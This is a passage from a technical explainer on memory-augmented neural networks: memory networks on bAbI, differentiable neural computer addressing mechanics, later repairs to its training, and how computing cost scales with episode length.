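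On some tasks, training could fail badly depending on the random starting weights, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained each network ten times and kept the run with the lowest training error. They also found it useful to start training without the softmax in the hops and put it back later, which cut the error on one task from 52.1% to 1.6%.

### The bAbI questions

The test for these networks was bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, generating the tasks from a simulated world of about four people, six places and three objects. Each task tests one skill, such as combining two facts, counting, or finding a route between rooms. The answers are single words or short lists, and a network passes a task at 95% accuracy, a threshold that Weston and colleagues call arbitrary. They also extended the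 2014 memory network so that it set its own number of searches and took account of word order. With labelled facts and 1,000 training questions per task, these changes raised its mean accuracy from 75% to 93%.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared this extended network with three that learned without labels:

| Network | Labelled facts | Mean error (tasks failed), 1,000 examples per task | Mean error (tasks failed), 10,000 examples per task |
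|---|---|---|---|
| Extended memory network | Yes | 6.7% (4) | 3.2% (2) |
| Memory network, hard choice | No | 40.2% (18) | 39.2% (17) |
| End-to-end memory network, best version | No | 12.4% (11) | 4.2% (3) |
| LSTM | No | 51.3% (20) | 36.4% (16) |

Without labels, the hard-choice network selected its supporting facts with a heuristic based on shared words, and ten times more data hardly improved its results. The softmax version performed nearly as well as the labelled network once it had enough examples. Even the simplest softmax version, which ignored word order, had an error of 25.1% with 1,000 examples, so the later refinements account for only part of the gain.

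Adding hops also lowered the mean error of otherwise identical networks, from 25.8% with one hop to 15.6% with two and 13.3% with three. On the task that requires two facts, a second hop cut the error from 62.0% to 15.6%. Some odd failures don't show in the averages, however. The version with a mean error of 4.2% was the only one to solve route-finding, but it got 51.8% of the questions wrong on simple induction, which several smaller versions had solved.

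In their original form, these tasks no longer separate strong systems from weak ones. *MEMO* (2020) describes a later memory network that solved all 20, and *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) found that many models reached perfect accuracy on bAbI tasks with 9,000 training examples. Language models can attempt the questions without training on them. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming* (2023), a version of GPT-3 scored 80.3% after seeing a few examples and 86.2% when the examples spelled out the reasoning. It reached 99.99% when it only translated the sentences into logical statements and a logic program worked out the answer. GPT-3 is several generations old, so current models should score at least as well.

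A harder version of the questions, called BABILong, scatters the facts through long passages from books. In June 2026, *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* still described its three-fact task as unsaturated even among frontier models. The difficulty is now mostly in finding the facts. *STILL* (2026) reports results for a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that could keep only 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) in its cache. The model answered every one-fact question correctly when there was no padding, but only 10% of them when the text was 4,000 tokens long.

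### Stored entries that never change

In an NTM, the contents of a row depend on earlier writes, which depend on what the controller had read before them, so the computer has to work through the steps in order. In an end-to-end memory network, each key and value depends only on its own sentence and that sentence's position, so the computer can calculate them all at the same time. Only the hops have to run in sequence, and there are three of them however long the story is. The gradient also has a short path from the answer back to any sentence. In the corridor task, an observation of the sign stored this way would still be intact at step 1,000, because the network doesn't erase what it stores.

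This design can't revise or summarise what it has stored. An NTM can keep a running count in one row, but a memory network has to reread the individual sentences each time. The softmax also makes counting awkward, because averaging three equally good matches with the same value gives the same result as a single match. The network has to work around this. On bAbI's counting task, the best error fell from about 10% to 2% with ten times more training data.

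The table also grows with the input. Sukhbaatar and colleagues kept only the last 50 sentences, but stories in the three-fact task average 52, according to *What's my model inside of?* (2024), so the model could not read some of the early facts. They warned that smooth lookups might not scale to much larger memories. The matrices $A$ and $C$ also keep changing during training, so vectors computed earlier go out of date. Weston and colleagues had stored the original text for this reason and recomputed its vectors when needed.

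### From memory networks to transformers

In the end-to-end network, the key and the value are two encodings of the same sentence. Miller, Fisch and colleagues (2016), in *Key-Value Memory Networks for Directly Reading Documents*, let the key and value hold different content. For a fact about the film *Blade Runner*, the key might contain the film and the relation "directed by", and the value the name Ridley Scott. The key can then resemble the question while the value resembles the answer. On questions about films, this raised accuracy from 78.5% to 93.9% with a database as the memory, and from 69.9% to 76.2% with Wikipedia articles.

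The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, uses nearly the same read. For the query $q_t$ at position $t$ it computes

$$w_t(i) = \frac{e^{q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{W}}}{\sum_j e^{q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{W}}}, \qquad m_t = \sum_i w_t(i)\, v_i$$

and adds the result to the vector at that position, much as a hop adds its read to the query. The division by $\sqrt{W}$ is new. Inner products of long vectors tend to be large, which would make the softmax so sharp that little gradient gets through.

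The larger change in the transformer is that every position has its own query, whereas a memory network has one query for the whole story. The representation of a sentence about John can therefore include information from other sentences before anyone asks about him. Each transformer layer also runs several reads in parallel, eight in the original design, and then passes each position through a small feedforward network. Vaswani and colleagues list end-to-end memory networks among the forerunners of their design, along with the attention mechanisms of translation networks.

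When a transformer generates text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Its keys and values therefore stay fixed once computed, like the rows of a memory network, so the computer can store them in a key-value cache for later steps. This cache also serves as the memory of transformer agents.

### Learning a new category from one example

In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) kept the NTM's rewritable table but removed its ability to move between neighbouring rows. Their task used Omniglot, a collection of over 1,600 handwritten characters. In each episode, the network saw 50 images of five characters it had not seen in training and had to give each image an arbitrary label. The correct label arrived one step after the image. The labels changed between episodes, so the trained weights could not store them,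 and the network had to write each pairing of character and label into its memory.

Each read weights the memory rows by a softmax over their cosine similarities to a key. The published formula has no key strength $\beta$, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. In the 128-row memory that Santoro and colleagues used, even a perfectly matching row would then get at most 5.5% of the weight. Either the network learned to work with reads that average over many rows, or the code included a key strength that the formula omits.

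Writing follows a rule called least recently used access. The network keeps a usage score for every row, which rises when a head reads or writes the row and otherwise decays:

$$w^u_t = \lambda\, w^u_{t-1} + w^r_t + w^w_t, \qquad w^w_t = g\, w^r_{t-1} + (1 - g)\, w^{lu}_{t-1}$$

Here $w^r$ and $w^w$ are the read and write weightings, $\lambda$ is 0.99, and $w^{lu}$ is 1 for the least used rows and 0 for the rest. The trained gate $g$ controls whether the network updates the row it has just read or fills a little-used one. Before each write, the network sets the least used row to zero, even if the gate then directs the new content to another row. Gradients reach the gate and the content of the write but cannot pass through the ranking of rows by usage, which is a fixed rule.

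The rule lets the NTM reuse rows, but it treats rows that haven't been used recently as no longer needed. If the corridor agent had 128 rows and filled a new one at every step, the sign would be the first observation overwritten, at about step 129, unless the agent kept reading it.

With five characters per episode, the share of correct labels was as follows:

| | 1st showing | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
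|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with external memory | 36.4% | 82.8% | 94.9% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 24.4% | 49.5% | 63.6% | 62.5% |
| Humans | 34.5% | 57.3% | 81.4% | 92.4% |

Random guessing would score 20% on the first showing. The memory network did better, apparently because an image that matched nothing in the table was unlikely to have a label already in use. The human figures come from only nine people, who could not take notes or look back at earlier images.

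A harder version, with 15 characters per episode and five-letter strings as labels (3,125 possibilities), tested the writing rule itself. On the second showing, accuracy was 62.6% with the new rule and 35.4% with the NTM's own addressing. By the tenth, the figures were 95.3% and 88.4%. An LSTM without a table reached 12.7%. A feedforward controller with the new rule reached 43.4%, probably because it cannot hold the image until its label arrives a step later.

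Santoro and colleagues normally cleared the memory between episodes. When they didn't, learning on five characters became much slower because pairings from earlier episodes interfered with the current ones. A version with ten characters still reached comparable accuracy. *Learning to Remember Rare Events* (2017) studied memory that persists from one example to the next. Its network returned to hard choices of rows, and an extra loss term trained it to make good queries.

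## 2016: the differentiable neural computer

The differentiable neural computer (DNC) keeps most of the NTM: the controller, the memory matrix, content lookup, and writes that erase before they add. Graves and colleagues, who published it in *Nature* in October 2016, removed the shifts between neighbouring rows and added two records that the network updates at every step. A usage vector records how full each row is, and a temporal link matrix records the order in which the network wrote to them. The network can therefore write to any free row and still read the contents back in sequence later.

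The DNC has one write head and one or more read heads. With a single read head and 20 numbers per location, the controller outputs 88 settings, against 92 for an NTM with one head of each kind. The mechanisms the DNC adds to the NTM are almost entirely fixed formulas, so they give the controller no more settings to learn. At each step the DNC writes before it reads, so a read can return something stored in that same step. The vectors it reads contribute directly to that step's output and also go into the controller's input at the next step.

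### Finding a free location

The usage $u_t(i)$ of location $i$ is a number between 0 (free) and 1 (in use). All usages start at 0, and writing to a location raises its usage. Reading can lower it, but only if the controller opens the free gate $f^n_t$ of the read head $n$ that did the reading. The retention $\psi_t(i)$ combines the effects of all the read heads:

$$\psi_t(i) = \prod_n \big(1 - f^n_t\, w^{r,n}_{t-1}(i)\big)$$

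$$u_t(i) = \big(u_{t-1}(i) + w^w_{t-1}(i) - u_{t-1}(i)\,w^w_{t-1}(i)\big)\,\psi_t(i)$$

Here $w^{r,n}$ is the weighting of read head $n$ and $w^w$ is the write weighting. Suppose a location has a usage of 0.5 and the network writes to it with a weight of 0.8. The term in brackets is then 0.9. If a read head also reads the location in that step with a weight of 0.9, opening that head's free gate reduces the usage to 0.09, and closing it leaves the usage at 0.9.

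In *A bit-by-bit guide to the equations governing differentiable neural computers*, Pérez-Ortiz (2017) was unsure why the formula subtracts a product, but guessed that this keeps the usage from exceeding 1. The guess is correct, because the bracket equals $1 - (1-u)(1-w)$, which cannot exceed 1 when $u$ and $w$ are between 0 and 1. A write with weight $w$ therefore takes up a share $w$ of the capacity that was still free.

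To choose a location for new content, the DNC sorts all the locations from least to most used. With $\phi_t(j)$ for the $j$-th location in this free list, the allocation weighting is

$$a_t(\phi_t(j)) = \big(1 - u_t(\phi_t(j))\big) \prod_{i=1}^{j-1} u_t(\phi_t(i))$$

A location's weight is its own free share, multiplied by the usages of all the locations ahead of it in the list. For three locations with usages of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the calculation runs as follows:

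| Place in the free list | Location | Usage | Free share | Product of usages ahead | Allocation weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The weights add up to 0.955, which is one minus the product of the three usages. If some location is completely free, that product is zero and the first free location in the list gets all the weight. If every usage is exactly 1, all the weights are zero, and the controller has to free a location before it can allocate again. When a large table is nearly full, new content is spread thinly across all of it. For example, with 128 locations each at a usage of 0.99, the weights add up to 0.72, but no location gets more than 0.01.

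The sort is the only step that is not smooth. For example, two locations with usages of 0.49 and 0.51 get weights of 0.51 and 0.24. If the first usage rises to 0.52, the order flips and that location's weight drops from 0.51 to 0.24. Graves and colleagues ignored these jumps when computing gradients because the jumps did not seem to matter for learning. In effect, training treats the order of the list as fixed and adjusts only the usages. This still lets more of the training signal through than Santoro and colleagues' rule, which passes no gradient through the choice of the least used row.

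Two gates then determine the write weighting:

$$w^w_t = g^w_t \big[\, g^a_t\, a_t + (1 - g^a_t)\, c^w_t \,\big]$$

The allocation gate $g^a_t$ mixes the allocation weighting with a content weighting $c^w_t$, so the controller can fill a new location or update one it finds by its content. The write gate $g^w_t$ scales the whole write, so a value of 0 leaves the table unchanged. The NTM has no write gate. In the corridor, a DNC agent could store the sign at step 1 and keep the write gate near 0 as it walks past the blank walls. Even if the write head focused entirely on the sign's row with full erasure at every step, a gate of 0.0001 would preserve 90% of the content until step 1,000.

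If the agent instead filled the table with observations of blank walls, the sign's high usage would largely protect its row from being overwritten, which would not happen under the least recently used rule. Later observations would then have no row.

### Recording the order of writes

Usage does not record when the network wrote to a location. For this, the DNC keeps a precedence weighting $p_t$, whose entry $p_t(i)$ is the degree to which location $i$ was the last one written, and the link matrix $L_t$. An entry $L_t(i,j)$ close to 1 means that the network wrote to location $i$ directly after location $j$. Both start at zero, the diagonal of $L_t$ stays at zero, and the updates are

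$$p_t = \Big(1 - \sum_i w^w_t(i)\Big)\, p_{t-1} + w^w_t$$

$$L_t(i,j) = \big(1 - w^w_t(i) - w^w_t(j)\big)\, L_{t-1}(i,j) + w^w_t(i)\, p_{t-1}(j)$$

In the second formula, the term with $L_{t-1}$ removes old links to and from a location that the network is overwriting, and the term with $p_{t-1}$ adds a link from the last location written. Pérez-Ortiz illustrates the matrix with a table of four locations and three writes, each with all its weight on one location:

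1. The network writes to location 2. There was no earlier write, so no link forms, and the precedence weighting now points to location 2.
2. It writes to location 4. This sets $L(4,2)$ to 1 and moves the precedence to location 4.
3. It writes to location 1, which sets $L(1,4)$ to 1. The link from 2 to 4 survives because this write touched neither of them.

The following table shows the resulting matrix, with $L(i,j)$ in row $i$ and column $j$:

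| | After location 1 | After location 2 | After location 3 | After location 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Location 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Location 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Location 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A read head moves forwards by multiplying this matrix by its previous read weighting, and backwards by using the transpose, which swaps rows and columns:

$$f_t = L_t\, w^r_{t-1}, \qquad b_t = L_t^{\top} w^r_{t-1}$$

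If the head has just read location 4, its weighting is (0, 0, 0, 1). The forward product is (1, 0, 0, 0), which is location 1, and the backward product is (0, 1, 0, 0), which is location 2. Moving forwards from location 1 gives only zeros, since the network has written nothing since writing there.

The precedence weighting allows the matrix to link consecutive writes even when there is a pause between them. If the network wrote nothing for 100 steps before its third write, the precedence would stay on location 4, and the same link would form. The matrix also replaces outdated links when the network reuses a location. If a fourth write goes to location 2, the update deletes the link from 2 to 4 and adds one from 1 to 2, so the recorded order becomes 4, 1, 2.

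Each read head finally mixes three ways of moving, using a read mode $\pi_t$ of three non-negative numbers that sum to one:

$$w^r_t = \pi_t(1)\, b_t + \pi_t(2)\, c^r_t + \pi_t(3)\, f_t$$

Here $c^r_t$ is the content weighting for the head's key. A read mode of (0, 1, 0) gives a pure content lookup, and (0, 0, 1) steps through the table in the order of the writes and ignores the key. (The link matrix has $N^2$ entries, which makes it expensive for large tables.)

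Graves and colleagues tested these mechanisms on copying tasks, using a feedforward controller that could not hold the data itself. In one test, the DNC had to copy ten short sequences one after another, a total of 50 vectors, with only ten memory locations. It opened the free gate as it read and the allocation gate as it wrote, repeatedly reusing the same locations. In another test, it had to copy sequences of up to 100 vectors. Networks with a link matrix learned a procedure that also worked on longer sequences, while networks without one could not easily solve the task.

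### Stories and graphs

On the bAbI questions, a single DNC trained on all 20 tasks together, with 10,000 examples of each, had a mean error of 3.8% and failed two tasks. The best earlier network trained jointly, an end-to-end memory network, had a mean error of 7.5% and failed six. The 4.2% that Sukhbaatar and colleagues reported came from training on each task separately. The DNC's input was also harder to process, because it received the stories one word at a time, while the memory networks received whole sentences and so had a shorter sequence to search.

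The 3.8% error rate comes from the best of 20 training runs, which Graves and colleagues picked by its error on separate validation questions. The average over the 20 runs was 16.7%. On route-finding, the best run got 3.9% of the questions wrong, and the average was 64.6%. Training usually did not go well, so the 3.8% shows what the design can do in a good run.

The graph experiments tested whether a DNC could store a structure and then reason about it. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by labelled connections. The network received the connections in random order, one (from, to, label) triple per step, and then received a question. Graves and colleagues generated new graphs with random three-digit labels throughout training, so the trained weights could not contain the answers.

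In the traversal task, the network receives a starting node and a list of connection labels, and has to name every node along the way. The best LSTM from an extensive hyperparameter search never finished the first and easiest lesson, reaching 37% accuracy after almost two million examples. The DNC reached 98.8% on the final lesson after about one million examples.

Graves and colleagues then tested the DNC, without retraining, on a map of the central London Underground with 84 connections. It again scored 98.8% on random seven-step journeys. To examine how it found the answers, they used a simple classifier to translate the contents of the memory back into triples. The DNC had written each connection to its own location. When it answered, one read head followed the links forwards to retrieve the travel instructions in order, while another used content lookup to find the stations. For a journey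 from Oxford Circus eastwards on the Central line, the lookup key contained the station and the line but no destination. The best match was the complete triple, which supplied the missing destination, Tottenham Court Road.

This procedure needs one location per connection, and a further test is consistent with that. Graves and colleagues varied the number of locations in the table of a traversal network trained with 256, and the size of the graph it could handle rose and fell with that number.

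Finding a shortest path between two stations was much harder. After the question, the network had ten time steps without input to plan a route, which it then had to output. The researchers restricted its output to connections that left the current station. In training, a perfect planner supplied the correct next move at every step and sometimes made the move itself. The DNC's reads spread outwards from both stations until they met, which is a sensible way to search, but it found a shortest route for only 55.3% of all station pairs that were four steps apart.

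The family tree test separated what the network stores in its weights from what it stores in its table. The researchers defined 400 relation labels, each of which stood for a fixed sequence of two to five simple relations, such as "mother" followed by "brother". They never showed the network these definitions, so it had to learn them from its errors and store them in its weights. The tree itself was new, so the network had to store it in the table. The DNC correctly answered 81.8% of questions about four-step relations, such as who Freya's maternal great-uncle is.

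### A block puzzle learned from rewards

In the experiments above, the network learned from correct answers. In the last experiment, Graves and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on a puzzle called Mini-SHRDLU, named after a 1970s program that moved blocks on command. The board is a 3-by-3 grid with up to six numbered blocks. A goal is a set of conditions such as "block 6 is below block 2". The agent first receives up to ten goals, one condition per step. Each goal is named by a letter and has up to six conditions. The agent then sees the letter of one goal and has to rearrange the blocks to meet that goal's conditions. It can see the whole board throughout, but the conditions do not appear again, so it has to remember them.

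At each turn the agent can move the top block of one column to another column, or pass. The reward is the number of conditions the board satisfies, with small deductions for impossible moves and a penalty for undoing a finished goal. One DNC chose the moves, and another predicted future rewards to make the training signal less noisy. For every episode, the researchers ran backpropagation through time over the goals as well as the moves, which allowed a successful move to reinforce the write that had stored its goal. This was computationally feasible because the instructions took at most 60 steps.

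Graves and colleagues trained the agent on a curriculum, a series of lessons with gradually more blocks, goals, conditions and necessary moves. The agent moved to the next lesson when it satisfied 85% of the conditions on average. They did 20 training runs with the DNC and 20 with an LSTM, and only the DNC could complete the curriculum.

They also looked for signs of planning. Using data from 800 episodes, they trained a simple classifier to predict the agent's later moves from the contents of the memory locations that held the chosen goal, recorded just after the DNC wrote them. The classifier identified the first move 89% of the time, against 17% for a guess based on how often each move occurs. At the time of these writes, the agent did not yet know which goal it would have to carry out, and its first move could be up to about 60 steps away. In *Differentiable neural computers*, Wayne and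 Graves (2016) compared the stored goals to subroutines, small programs that the network can run on request.

The result is good evidence that the DNC computed a first move for each goal as it stored that goal. It is less certain that the agent later acted on the stored move, because a classifier can find information that the network does not use. Changing the stored content and watching the agent's moves would have tested this more directly.

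All these tasks are synthetic, and none needed more than 512 locations. Synthetic tasks are well suited to showing that gradient descent can find a procedure that uses a table, because researchers can generate unlimited examples and check what the network stored. They are much weaker evidence of how a DNC would handle raw observations. Every fact arrived as a triple or condition that fitted into one location, and the graphs and goals contained no noise, whereas an agent with a camera would have to work out what to store. Graves and colleagues acknowledged that real data would require thousands or millions of locations.

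On the graph and puzzle tasks, the paper compared the DNC only with an LSTM, so the results don't establish its summary's claim that such tasks are inaccessible to networks without external read-write memory. A memory network, which stores every input and never rewrites it, might also have managed graph traversal. Except on bAbI, the DNC learned only with a curriculum, which requires a designer who can produce easier versions of the task.

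### Why training often failed

Other groups investigated why the average bAbI run did so much worse than the best one. Franke, Niehues and Waibel (2018), in *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering*, trained identical DNCs from different random starting weights and measured how much the memory contributed to each answer. In the runs that failed, it contributed almost nothing. Franke and colleagues suspected that the network learned to answer with the controller alone because the controller connects directly to the output and the vectors read from memory are mostly noise early in training.

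Their remedy, bypass dropout, switches off randomly chosen parts of the direct connection during training. They also normalised the controller's signals, rescaling them to a standard average and spread. They removed the link matrix too, because the trained networks hardly used the temporal links on bAbI. This cut memory use by 30% to 70% and computing time by 10% to 50%, and left the mean error about the same, at 17.6%. Adding bypass dropout alone lowered the error to 9.7%, which supports their diagnosis, and adding normalisation as well lowered it to 6.3%.

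A second controller that read the story backwards reduced the error further, to 3.2%. This helps with a finished text, because the network can take the question into account while it reads the story. An agent cannot use a backward controller, because that controller would need observations from the future.

Most of the remaining error came from the induction task, in which the network has to infer an animal's colour from other animals of the same kind. Franke and colleagues found a flaw in the data that lets a network answer correctly more than half the time by naming the colour mentioned most often. Training tends to get stuck on that shortcut, so they first trained on altered stories in which no colour or animal occurred twice, then returned to the originals. The error on this task fell from about 50% to zero, and the mean error over all tasks fell to 0.4%.

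They also tested the design on real text, asking it to fill in a missing name in summaries of CNN news articles that averaged 775 words. Without tuning for the task, it got 69.0% right without the backward controller and 69.8% with it. The best specialised system in their comparison got 77.9%.

*Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2019) describes three faults in the addressing formulas, each with a fairly simple repair.

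The first fault is in content lookup. The DNC compares the key with the entire row, including the data to be retrieved. Suppose the first two numbers in a row identify an item and the last two hold its data, and the network searches with the key (1, 0, 0, 0). The correct row, (1, 0, 2, 2), has a cosine similarity to the key of only 0.33, because its data makes the vector long. The row (1, 1, 0, 0) belongs to another item but scores 0.71. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller emit a mask, which multiplies both the key and the row before the comparison. With the mask (1, 1, 0, 0), the correct row scores 1 and the wrong one still scores 0.71.

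Memory networks avoid this problem by storing separate keys and values. A mask is more flexible because the controller can change it for each lookup. In a test where the network was given either half of a stored item and had to retrieve the other, the mask switched when the given half changed.

Another fault concerns freed locations. When a free gate opens, the DNC lowers a location's usage but leaves its contents in place, so a content lookup can still find data that the network has finished with. Csordás and Schmidhuber multiply the contents by the retention $\psi_t$ as well:

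$$M_t(i) = \psi_t(i)\, M_{t-1}(i) \odot \big(1 - w^w_t(i)\, e_t\big) + w^w_t(i)\, v_t$$

Shrinking a vector does not change its direction, so in theory its cosine similarity should stay the same. In practice, programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When a row is almost empty, this constant is larger than the row's length and pushes its score towards zero.

The remaining problem is that a write touching several locations leaves blurred links, and each step along them blurs the read weighting further. If each step sends 80% of the weight to the right location, only about 11% is still in the right place after ten steps. The fix is to apply the NTM's sharpening step to the forward and backward weightings. Before this change, the network Csordás and Schmidhuber examined relied on content lookup and barely used its links, even for copying. Afterwards, it used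 them for every block.

Csordás and Schmidhuber tested the repairs on a longer version of the copying task, with up to 14 sequences of up to eight vectors and a table of 16 locations. The original DNC failed, and its output became visibly blurred from about step 50. The network with wiped locations and sharper links made no errors. They think the original solves short versions by marking the start of each sequence with a different key, which stops working when there are many sequences, but they could not confirm this from the stored vectors.

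The table gives the mean bAbI error over several training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Version of the DNC | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Original, Graves and colleagues | 16.7% ± 7.6 |
| Franke and colleagues: no links | 17.6% ± 1.6 |
| No links, normalisation | 13.6% ± 3.3 |
| No links, bypass dropout | 9.7% ± 2.9 |
| No links, normalisation and bypass dropout | 6.3% ± 2.7 |
| The same with a backward controller | 3.2% ± 0.5 |
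| Csordás and Schmidhuber: their copy of the original | 16.9% ± 5.2 |
| Wiping and sharpening | 15.3% ± 3.5 |
| Masking and sharpening | 10.5% ± 1.9 |
| Masking and wiping | 9.5% ± 1.6 |
| Masking, wiping and sharpening | 11.0% ± 3.8 |

Masking accounts for most of the second group's gain, since the only repaired version without it hardly improved on the original. Sharpening made the average slightly worse, although it was essential for the long copying task. Both groups say the links contribute little on bAbI because answering its questions rarely requires reading the story in order. The two groups' figures are not strictly comparable, because the groups used different training settings and Csordás and Schmidhuber stopped after a fixed 500,000 steps.

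Even after these repairs, Liang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *A Brain-inspired Memory Transformation based Differentiable Neural Computer for Reasoning-based Question Answering*, listed high complexity, slow convergence and poor robustness as the limits of the differentiable neural computer.

### Planning time and larger tables

The ten planning steps used in 2016 were another weakness. In *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024) pointed out that searching a larger graph takes more steps, so no fixed number is enough for every size. They trained DNCs to find shortest paths in graphs with up to 75 connections and tested them on larger ones. Networks with ten planning steps did poorly. Those with one step per connection did much better and took no more computation to train. Networks with a large fixed number of steps were nearly as accurate, but took four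 times as much computation to train.

The networks had also learned different procedures. Networks trained with ten steps worked only with about 5 to 15 steps in the test. Those trained with a variable number reached high accuracy once they had enough steps and mostly kept it with more, as if they had finished the search and were holding the answer. The ten-step limit may therefore explain part of the 55.3% on the Underground, although Shamshoum and colleagues did not rerun that test. Ten steps were enough for associative recall, which needs hardly any search.

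Shamshoum and colleagues also found that a trained DNC cannot always use a larger table without adjustment. Enlarging the table had worked for traversal in 2016, but when they enlarged the table of a shortest-path network from 200 to 1,000 locations, its accuracy fell to nearly zero. The cause is the softmax in content lookup. If one location matches the key perfectly, all the others score 0, and the key strength $\beta$ is 5, the match gets 43% of the weight among 200 locations but only 13% among 1,000. Dividing $\beta$ by 0.65, the value they found by trial for a fivefold enlargement, raises the 13% to 69%. With this correction, their network could handle much larger graphs but lost some accuracy on small ones. They avoided this loss by enlarging the table only when the input began to fill it.

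Even with enough planning time, some training runs failed solely because of their random starting weights. The failed networks could not hold an answer beyond the exact step at which it had always been due in training. Shamshoum and colleagues continued training some of them with a random number of extra planning steps, which made the timing of the answer unpredictable. This repaired a failed run on associative recall, and they saw similar results on shortest paths. Adding the same average number of steps without the randomness made no noticeable difference.

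## How computing cost grows with the length of an episode

The 2016 experiments with the differentiable neural computer (DNC) used at most 512 memory locations. An agent that acts 15 times a second and stores one vector per step would fill them in 34 seconds. Longer episodes therefore tend to need larger memories, which increase the computation at every step.

### A table of fixed size

A content lookup compares the key with every row, which takes $NW$ multiplications, and averaging the rows takes another $NW$. A write changes every number in the table, so it also takes a small multiple of $NW$. The link matrix has $N^2$ entries, and the DNC updates all of them at every step. Each read head then multiplies the matrix by a weighting twice. If $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the number of heads, the memory's computation over an episode is about

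$$T\,(a\,NW + b\,N^2)$$

As long as $N$ stays the same, computation grows linearly with the episode length $T$, as it does with an LSTM. An episode of 2,000 steps takes twice as much computation as one of 1,000.

The link matrix is $N/W$ times as large as the table, so it is the larger of the two when there are more locations than numbers in each location. Franke and colleagues examined a DNC with 192 locations of 64 numbers, which makes the link matrix three times as large as the table. In training, the link mechanism took half of the storage used by the whole network, including the controller. The DNC needed more than twice as much storage as an LSTM and took four times as long per training example.

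Training multiplies the storage by $T$. To compute the gradient for a read, the backward pass needs the memory as it was at that read, but later writes have changed it. A straightforward program therefore saves a copy of the table and the link matrix at every step, for a total of $T(NW + N^2)$ numbers.

In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) measured the storage used by a neural Turing machine that ran for 100 steps. It used about 31 MB with 64 memory locations and 31 GB with 64,000, so storage grew roughly in proportion to the number of locations. Saving one copy of the larger table per step would take only 0.8 GB per sequence. A real program also saves many intermediate results, so the storage figures below are minimums.

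### One location for every step

An agent often cannot tell in advance which observation it will need later. It can avoid the choice by storing all of them, one location per step, so that $N = T$. The totals for the episode then become

$$T \cdot TW = T^2 W \ \text{ for content lookup}, \qquad T \cdot T^2 = T^3 \ \text{ for the links}$$

The memory needed for saved copies grows in the same way, because the program saves $T$ copies each of a table with $TW$ numbers and a link matrix with $T^2$ numbers. An episode twice as long needs four times as much computation for lookups and eight times as much for links. The program can skip rows that are still empty, which halves the computation for lookups but doesn't change how fast it grows.

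These totals come from storing everything, which many tasks don't require. In the corridor, one row containing the sign would be enough. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same task to compare how many observations an agent stores with how many it needs. In a corridor of length $L$, an agent that keeps only its latest observations has to keep $L + 2$ of them, although it needs only two, the sign and the current observation. A DNC could use its write gate to manage with a small table, but it would have to learn to do this from rewards that arrive long afterwards. Storing everything avoids that problem but requires more computation.

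### Is the differentiable neural computer quadratic?

Wayne and colleagues introduced MERLIN, an agent with an external memory, in 2018. They compared it with a DNC agent only on a short card game, and explained in two places why they left the DNC out of the other tasks. In a figure caption, they wrote that the DNC's computational complexity "scales quadratically with time steps if no approximations are made". In the methods section, they instead wrote that the complexity of one component is quadratic in the size of the memory.

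The statement in the methods section is correct as it stands, since the link matrix takes $N^2$ operations per step. The caption needs an extra assumption, because with a table of fixed size the cost is linear in the number of time steps, $T$. Wayne and colleagues probably assumed one memory location per step. Their agents took 15 steps a second, so a 90-second episode had 1,350 steps, and MERLIN's table had 1,350 rows. Under that assumption, the DNC's computing cost is quadratic in $T$ for a single step and cubic for the whole episode.

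The caption could also refer to the total computation for content lookup, which is quadratic over an episode when $N = T$. But that would not distinguish the DNC from MERLIN, which also searches its table by content and so has quadratic lookups over the episode too. The DNC requires more computation because of its link matrix.

The condition "if no approximations are made" also matters, because Graves and colleagues had already published an approximation. It keeps only the $K$ largest entries of the write and precedence weightings, and deletes every link weaker than $1/K$. The links into or out of a location sum to at most one, so at most $K$ remain in each direction. This reduces storage to the order of $N$ and computation to the order of $N \log N$ per step, and $K = 8$ appeared to be enough whatever the size of the memory. With $N = T$, the links then require about $T^2 \log T$ operations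 over an episode, not much more than the lookups. Computing cost was therefore a good reason to avoid the unmodified DNC in long episodes, but it did not rule out recording the order of writes.

None of this mattered in the card game, because an episode had only 24 steps and the table had only 40 rows. A full link matrix would take 6.4 kB, and 24 copies of it would take 154 kB.

### The storage in bytes

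In the 90-second episodes, the table had 1,350 rows of 400 numbers each. At 4 bytes per 32-bit number, the table takes $1{,}350 \times 400 \times 4$ bytes, or 2.16 MB. A link matrix for the same table would take $1{,}350^2 \times 4$ bytes, or 7.3 MB. Neither is large, but storing a copy of each at every step brings the total to almost 13 GB.

The longest task in the 2018 paper lasted six minutes, or 5,400 steps. MERLIN kept 1,350 memory rows for this task and reused the rows it had read least. The right half of the following table shows what storing one row per step would have required.

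| What the program stores | Table, 1,350 steps | Links, 1,350 steps | Table, 5,400 steps | Links, 5,400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 2.16 MB | 7.3 MB | 8.6 MB | 117 MB |
| A copy at every step | 2.9 GB | 9.8 GB | 47 GB | 630 GB |
| Copies at checkpoints, with recomputation | 0.16 GB | 0.54 GB | 1.3 GB | 17 GB |
| Copies for the last 20 steps | 43 MB | 146 MB | 173 MB | 2.3 GB |
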